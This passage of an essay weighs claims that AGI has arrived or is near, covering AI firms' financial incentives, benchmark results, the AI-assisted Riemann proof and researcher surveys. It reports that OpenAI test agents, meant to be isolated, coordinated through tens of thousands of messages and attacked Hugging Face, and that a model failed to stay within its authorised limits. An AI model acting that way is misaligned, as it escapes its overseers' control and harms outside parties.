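3. Will innovations outpace bottlenecks? If they do, progress keeps accelerating. If the two keep pace with each other, progress is steady, and if bottlenecks win, it stagnates.

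According to Fisher and Severini, people who say AGI is on the horizon need favourable answers to all three questions, and those who call it inevitable need to be certain of those answers. As an example of misplaced confidence, they cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. But sceptics rely on assumptions too. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72%, though in the United States it has since passed 90%.

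Believers have less to prove than Fisher and Severini suggest, at least about when AGI will arrive. A company can hand its programming to AI without settling whether the AI is truly intelligent. Progress would only have to continue until AGI arrives, not accelerate forever.

Their most original point is that if AGI does become inevitable, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that thinks AGI is inevitable expects a rival to build it, so it spends heavily to get there first. The money buys chips and researchers, the models improve, and the improvement persuades rivals to spend more. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". He adds that young researchers follow the money into large language models while other approaches to AI are neglected.

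The argument that these forecasts are self-fulfilling is hard to combine with the suspicion that they are false, because a self-fulfilling forecast is accurate. But it does undermine the claim that AGI is inevitable, because if belief drives the race, people could slow it down if they stopped believing.

Belief, money and competition are also not enough to produce a technology that nobody involved knows how to build. In the 1980s the Reagan administration, worried about Japanese competition, spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative meant to produce broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute describes it as a failure even on its own terms, and cites it as a warning about today's spending because the earlier programme also relied on more computing power and data.

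### The money at stake

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first of the leading AI developers to list its shares on a stock market. It raised $81.3 billion from the public, more than any company had ever raised in a first sale of shares, and another $26 billion from companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Amodei and his six co-founders together held stakes worth nearly $150 billion.

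Anthropic's IPO gives critics a very direct link between a claim about history and a sale of shares. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) reports that the company invited investors to take part in one of the "seminal moments in human history". Amodei used nearly the same words on the day of the listing to describe the arrival of machine intelligence.

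Anthropic also has a large and growing business, with revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. The company spent about $14 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same nine months. But *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports computing commitments of nearly $900 billion, more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors and lenders keep believing that it will.

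OpenAI has a similar interest. In October 2026, it told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by year-end, according to an unnamed source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Lindsay quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion of industry-wide investment in American data centres by 2029.

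Investors had been losing confidence in the weeks before Anthropic's listing. They worried that AI companies were borrowing too much and might never earn enough to justify their spending. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 6.4%. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that by the day of the listing the wider Nasdaq market was more than 11% below its level in early October. Lichtenberg noted that the market lost all its gains for 2026 in the same week that Wang announced that superintelligence had arrived.

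Prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fit poorly with the idea that talk of AGI keeps investment coming. In early October, they thought the company might be worth as much as $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after market prices fell on 5 November. They were evidently paying attention to accounts and market prices. Talk of AGI may still have kept their estimates higher, but nobody can observe what investors would have paid without it.

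### Interested and possibly right

A claim can be true even when the people making it benefit from it. Drug companies profit when a trial succeeds, and some of their drugs work. It makes sense to give less weight to what interested parties say and more to evidence that other people can check. That is a reason to discount a company head's forecast heavily and METR's measurements of task length much less, although METR depends on the companies for part of its evidence about their internal work.

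The argument from interest can't show by itself that AGI is not imminent. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero because, he argues, computers don't care about anything and so can't exercise judgement as people do. If that argument failed, the billions of dollars at stake would give him no reason to keep his estimate so low.

Money also can't explain where the belief came from. Shane Legg suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" for a book published in 2007 and later co-founded DeepMind. He told MIT Technology Review that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put people on "the lunatic fringe". Ben Goertzel, who edited the book, had already run an AI start-up that went bust. Some people believed in AGI when it brought them ridicule and little money, and that belief led them to found the companies that later became valuable.

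Public claims about AGI can be biased even if everyone making them is sincere. Suppose a hundred researchers hold honest opinions about AGI, and investors fund the ten who expect it soonest. Those ten will run the companies and give the interviews, so the public will hear a much earlier date than the average researcher would give. Karpf can therefore be right that the insiders mean what they say, and the AI Now Institute can also be right that the public hears a distorted view. O'Sullivan goes further and says the claims are really all about profit, but he gives no evidence that company leaders privately expect something different.

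### Statements that cost the speaker

A statement is stronger evidence of sincerity when it goes against the speaker's interests. Two months before the listing, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. More than 1,100 industry employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

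A company that only wanted to protect its share price would have had good reason to avoid raising alarm about AI. If a slowdown reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, its founders would together lose about $1.5 billion, and many employees of AI companies own shares too. Alarm about AI may also have harmed the industry politically. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* mentions "doomsday warnings" as a source of unease, and suggests that opposition to data centres may have helped the Democrats sweep the midterm elections.

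However, each of these statements may have required less sacrifice than it seems. Anthropic promised to accept evaluators whatever its rivals did, but the slower pace Amodei wants depends on coordination. If all the companies slowed down together, the leaders would keep their lead and might save money on computing. Signing a letter with 1,100 others carries little personal risk. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited only weeks for a newer model. Zuckerberg's call to use most computing power to serve customers requires the least sacrifice, because customers pay for the service.

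Critics argue more broadly that the warnings advertise the product, because a machine that could destroy humanity must be very powerful and the people who understand it must be very important. O'Sullivan argues that company heads make themselves look indispensable by warning of catastrophe, and avoid democratic oversight by claiming a unique responsibility to prevent it. Lindsay adds that the safety rules the companies request would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The AI Now Institute thinks the warnings also encourage an arms race with China and lead more people to adopt AI.

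Eliezer Yudkowsky's career supports part of this argument. He has warned for about 25 years that AGI would probably kill everyone, and he wants the world to stop building it. Yet he is said to have introduced the investor Peter Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first big backers. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Warnings can therefore attract money to AI, but Yudkowsky plainly didn't issue his for that purpose, so the effect of a warning is poor evidence of the motive behind it.

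The theory also risks becoming impossible to refute. If optimism and alarm both serve the companies, nothing their leaders could say would count against it. Critics may have interests of their own too. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, treat critical scholars as one of three groups with competing stories about AI, alongside people who fear extinction and people who want to accelerate AI development. A government persuaded by the critics would presumably spend more on the problems they study.

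### What would tell the readings apart

The best evidence against the critics' reading would be a sacrifice that a company made alone, such as withholding a profitable model for a year while its rivals kept selling theirs. Advertising would then be a poor explanation for that company's claims. The critics' reading would be much more plausible if companies called for binding rules in public but lobbied against any rule that would limit their own models.

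Companies' private forecasts would also help, because their hiring plans and office leases depend on what their leaders really expect. Internal documents that assumed AGI was twenty years away would damage anyone who told investors it was two. Anthropic's share prospectus is less useful as evidence. It warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but American companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, so the warning may reflect legal caution.

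Researchers could also compare people who know the same things but have different financial stakes. If employees who own shares expected AGI much sooner than equally well-informed colleagues who had sold theirs, the shares might be influencing their judgement. But people who expect AGI soon also have more reason to keep their shares. A better study would follow the same people over time and check whether their forecasts changed after they sold.

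The founders' own share sales are easier to watch. WGCU reports that Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price but little more than 1% of what they owned. Keeping the rest is consistent with real confidence in the company, but it is weak evidence for now because insiders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell more. Heavy selling after that, while they still told others that AGI was a year or two away, would be much harder to explain.

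## Has AGI already arrived?

In 2026 several prominent people said that AGI was already here. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, made the most careful argument for this in February, in a comment in the journal *Nature* titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. The comment gives only their opinion, but the blogger treeofwoe, in *Well, That Happened Fast*, took it to mean that *Nature* itself had declared AGI.

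The four researchers start from a common informal definition, under which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that machines should be judged by the same standard as people. Everyone accepts that people have general intelligence, though no person can do everything. Most physicists couldn't write a sonnet in Mandarin, and nobody concludes that their intelligence is narrow. A machine could likewise be generally intelligent and still fail at some tasks. The researchers conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence", current language models have it too.

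The comment also answers the objection that language models are parrots that can only recombine what they have read. Current models solve new, unpublished mathematics problems, and training them on computer code improves their reasoning about other subjects. Critics who demand a discovery like relativity are asking for something that very few people have achieved.

That reply works well against anyone who equates general intelligence with genius. The comparison with individual people is weaker when it comes to learning. A physicist who needs Mandarin can study it for three years, whereas a language model's weights stay the same however long it is used. A list of what each can do today leaves out this ability to learn, which may be a large part of what we mean when we call people's intelligence general.

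Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, had made a looser claim in January. In the paper *2026: This is AGI*, which treeofwoe also quotes, Sequoia partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang admitted that the definition of AGI was "elusive" but said that agents able to work through long tasks were "functionally AGI". They also predicted that agents would reliably complete a full day's expert work by 2028, two years after the paper announced AGI, and a full year's by 2034.

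In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, when AI would meet a modest test for AGI, starting and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said he thought it already had, and noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He said an agent might make a simple app that became hugely popular for a while and then failed. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

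### Whether the singularity has begun

Other company heads went further and talked about the singularity. Hassabis said in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Musk and then Altman said that summer that the singularity had arrived. Huang dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". This was consistent with his claim that AGI had arrived, because his definition of AGI only required an AI to found one company.

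Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk cited AI systems that had solved open mathematical problems and broken into outside computers. The best-known break-in happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that he blamed the attack on incompetence. Engineers have known for years how to seal off a test system, and he thought OpenAI had failed to do it.

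Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the company heads had said what they meant by the word. He went through the likely meanings and rejected each one:

- Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people can still switch AI off. He pointed out that a human at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.
- People have not merged with computers, which is how Kurzweil described the singularity in an interview with TIME.
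- He doesn't think people have lost the ability to see into the future.
- AI does not far surpass every human at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires.

Marcus also tested AI against a list of ten achievements from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. By his count, AI could do no more than two of the ten. He counted before the Riemann proof, and somebody less sceptical might have scored AI higher. His test also required AI to be as good as the best human experts, a much higher standard than the *Nature* comment's.

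His point about control is less reassuring than he makes it sound. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A human started the test but didn't plan the attack. But OpenAI found the agents and contained them, so the incident is better evidence that its control was poor than that it had lost control altogether.

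Bostrom thinks people might pass the singularity without noticing. He compared it to falling into a large black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return while everything still looks normal. He told Business Insider that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but couldn't learn continually. He said using it was like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

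Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gave Live Science a related reason for doubt. An exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point, as Altman had written, so feeling that we live at a turning point is no evidence that we do. This undermines Musk's and Altman's announcements but doesn't show that they are wrong. On Bostrom's and Seth's view, we would only learn afterwards whether the announcements were right.

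### What three tests measure

Tests of AI are more informative than announcements, as long as one checks what each test requires. In the oldest, which Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people mistake its typed conversation for a human's. Seth calls it "a test of human gullibility". Researchers have since written harder tests, three of which come up often in arguments about AGI.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Best score at launch | Later score |
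|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects | under 10% (January 2025) | 64.7% (April 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, has an AI system play small games without instructions. The system has to discover through trial and error what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people, which stops a system from doing well by trying everything. People can solve every game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) first reported a best AI score of 0.37%, then raised it to 0.50% a month later. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra far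 exceeded that in September.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores from the same day because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each new screen, carries out the model's chosen move, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same whichever company made the model, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports both results and treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models.

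The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is too dismissive, because a weak model wouldn't score 99.9% however well a program managed its context. Customers also use a model with the software around it, so the higher score may be the better guide to what the whole system can do. But the 37-point gap shows how much the result depends on handling information from earlier in the game. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test, and the foundation said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI.

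FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Specialists wrote the problems, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, could occupy an expert for weeks. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, which cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Scores from before and after the correction therefore aren't quite comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

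Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions at the level of a doctoral student or above, in subjects from classics to chemistry. It tests knowledge and reasoning on questions that someone else has chosen. Anthropic reported the 64.7% score for Claude Mythos Preview, which could use tools such as web search. That was five months before GPT-6 Astra, so the score shouldn't be taken as the limit of current AI. Live Science reports that experts consider a very high score necessary for AGI but not proof of it.

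The rise in all three scores makes it hard to argue that AI can only repeat its training data, especially the rise on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are new to the model. But every task in these tests has a known solution and a scoring method, and none lasts for months. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb. AI can far outperform people on one test and fail at something a child can do, so an average of test scores wouldn't settle whether it has matched human ability.

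### What is verified about the Riemann proof

The strongest single piece of evidence that AI has reached expert level in at least one field is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is that the Riemann zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at inputs whose real part is 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays close to its expected value.

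Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks only that every step follows from basic axioms, not whether the proof is elegant or plausible. It works nothing like a language model. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because different versions are unlikely to share the same bug.

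Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such proof, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics in Lean.)

1. Is the formal statement the right one? The code uses the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
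2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same result.
3. Does it prove that statement, and not an easier one that looks similar? Two independent tools compared the two and found them identical.
4. Could the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several other checkers accepted it too. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

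The communities said they had "full confidence" in the proof, and the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed their statement, which covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked that part separately. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland found that the code's five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study such questions as how many primes end in 7. They don't cover every function to which people have extended the hypothesis.

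Reports disagree about the proof's length. Alpöge wrote in a note that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but admitted on 23 November that this figure was a joke. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave the 250,000-page figure in a picture caption on 4 December. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) put the real length at 60,000 pages.

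Neither number is a good measure of the mathematics, because most of the original code was unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions on 25 November. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day and found no errors.

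Checking a proof is different from understanding it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, observed that no human fully understands this one yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein has been writing an explanation with help from three AI systems. His second draft had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

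### Who found the proof

Checking the proof in Lean doesn't establish who had which idea. The main evidence is a note by Alpöge, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He based the approach on an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. One essential ingredient of that argument is hard to find among the whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of constructions known as theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain should have length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says Claude made tens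 of contributions as surprising as this one.

If this account is right, neither of them did it alone. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared them to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a press report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann hypothesis been solved?* The proof took months of expert guidance. In an article that Torres summarises, the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts the proof with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what AI can do unaided, though none of the problems was as famous.

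There is reason for caution about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, because the account rests on his word. He works for Anthropic, he used a version of Claude that the public can't try, and he made his announcement in the week the company listed its shares. Outsiders also struggle to follow his outline. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. None of this casts doubt on the theorem, since anyone can repeat the checks on the proof.

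People drew very different conclusions about AGI. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks we will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook people in arguably the hardest kind of human thought. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, because methods that solve it should make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

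Nobody can yet tell from the proof whether AI can invent new frameworks as well as prove conjectures. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that proving the hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, the proof contains at least one of these, but somebody will have to understand it before anyone can say which, and how much of the novelty came from Claude.

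### Research without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on work that nobody can check automatically. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, received the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so they couldn't have read the answers during training. They had to decide for themselves how to investigate each question, carry out the work and report what they found.

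Claude did all the engineering in both cases, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different company's model, produced a similar result when tested on one of the two cases, so the failure probably wasn't specific to Claude.

The original researchers had spent months on the same questions, so they were well placed to judge, though they may also have preferred their own approach. Both models were older than GPT-6 Astra and the version of Claude that Alpöge used, so newer ones might do better. But the task also differed from the Riemann proof, for which Riemann had supplied the question, Alpöge chose the approach and Lean could reject every mistake. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were given the question but had to choose an approach and decide when their evidence was good enough. A system that can write software and prove theorems but can't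 yet be trusted with those decisions does not match people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Which definition would end history

Whether AGI has arrived therefore depends on the definition, and so does what its arrival would mean.

| Definition | Do current systems meet it? | Would meeting it imply an end of history? |
|---|---|---|
| The breadth of intelligence we accept in one person (*Nature* comment) | Arguably yes, if learning over months isn't required | No. Billions of people already have it |
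| Agents that work through long tasks (Sequoia) | Yes, though not yet reliably | No |
| An AI that can build a billion-dollar company, however briefly (Huang) | Huang thinks so, but it needs a demonstration | No. People have founded many such companies |
| Parity with people on nearly all cognitive tasks | No. Open-ended research and learning on the job are the clearest gaps | Not by itself |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No. Much of that work is physical, and some employers are rehiring | It could end most paid work, but not politics or discovery |
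| Smarter than Nobel winners in most fields and able to work alone for weeks (Amodei) | In part. Mathematics comes closest | Not without further premises about growth and power |
| Far better than any person at every intellectual activity (Good) | No | It could end the need for human inventors, if his other premises hold |

Current systems plausibly meet only the definitions of AGI with the mildest consequences. Since the *Nature* comment appeared, Americans have voted in midterm elections, the stock market has fallen sharply, and mathematicians have begun arguing about who should count as the author of a proof. If AGI in that sense has arrived, it did not end history. Anyone who still expects AGI to end history must either mean a stronger kind of AGI or believe that the end will come later.

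A delay is possible, since electricity took decades to change factories. But then AGI's arrival alone wouldn't end history, and the claim would depend on what happens during the delay, such as whether AI takes over its own improvement or gives one government lasting control. An argument also can't legitimately use a weak definition of AGI to show that it is here and a strong one to describe what it will do. Creating Huang's short-lived app company might be a real achievement for an AI, but it wouldn't show whether a machine could leave people with nothing to invent.

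## How AGI dates are forecast, and how past forecasts have done

Today's systems don't meet the stronger definitions of AGI, so any date for meeting them is still a forecast. These forecasts usually come from four sources: individuals who name a date in public, surveys of researchers' guesses, forecasting platforms that combine predictions and score them later, and modellers who estimate how long each step towards AGI will take.

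Public statements get the most attention and are the hardest to score. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) quotes Hinton, who in 2023 expected AGI in "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", and Altman, who in early 2024 expected it in "5 years, give or take". Nobody can show until 2043 that Hinton's forecast was too early, and "give or take" means Altman's could still be defended in 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so no outcome in 2026 could have proved him wrong. Such statements rarely include a probability or a test, and many of the speakers have money at stake.

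### Asking researchers

AI Impacts has run the best-known survey four times, asking people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals when machines will outperform people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

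Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to respondents' answers and averaging those curves both require judgement calls. The averaged forecast can also give a date that hardly anyone believes in. If half the respondents were certain AGI would come by 2035 and the rest were certain it would come after 2100, the average probability would stay at 50% from 2035 to 2100.

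The survey asks about human-level performance in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions ask what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. These are the years in which the average chance reached 50%:

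| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the latest figures. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them.

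The two dates are far apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. One possible reason is that the occupations question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may remind people of difficulties they overlook when thinking about "tasks".

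A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some people how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. It asked others how likely high-level machine intelligence was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference probably came from the wording. The 2042 date is therefore much less precise than it looks.

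### Who answers

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023. When Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey.

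AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think this effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

These points mainly answer the suspicion that worried people inflated the risk estimates. If anything, the known gaps in the sample probably make the dates later than AI researchers as a whole would give. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

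Those employees may well expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff might know more, since they see models before the public does, but they might also have joined because they already expected AGI soon. Including more of them would probably make the survey's date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

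A smaller and more recent survey produced much earlier dates. The online publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years. Cybernews used a fairly undemanding definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

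In the same survey, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The two groups add up to 118% of the sample, so at least 18% must belong to both. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

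### Platforms and panels

Forecasting platforms give people a reason to be accurate. On Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast, and the site combines the forecasts and scores each person once the answer is known. Scoring works only if a question has exact rules. Metaculus's main AGI question requires one system to pass several tests, including assembling a complicated model car, so an AI that could do most office work might not qualify because it couldn't assemble the car. Grace and colleagues report that the platform's median forecast fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

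Scores can't yet be used to tell who is good at forecasting AGI, because no AGI question of this kind has been settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's main weaknesses. Language models drafted the review under human direction for the research organisation RAND. Somebody who has predicted many elections correctly may have no special skill at predicting an event decades away. Metaculus users can also see the combined forecast, so their predictions aren't fully independent.

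The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a standing panel instead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. FRI also asks superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

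- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

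People often shorten this to "experts expect AGI in 2050", which drops the condition. To get the overall chance, one has to multiply by 80%:

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. The date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

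The forecast is also about what the panel will say, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has confused with what will happen before. An early FRI report presented a result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, when experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Someone could be sure that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to think it had. FRI corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

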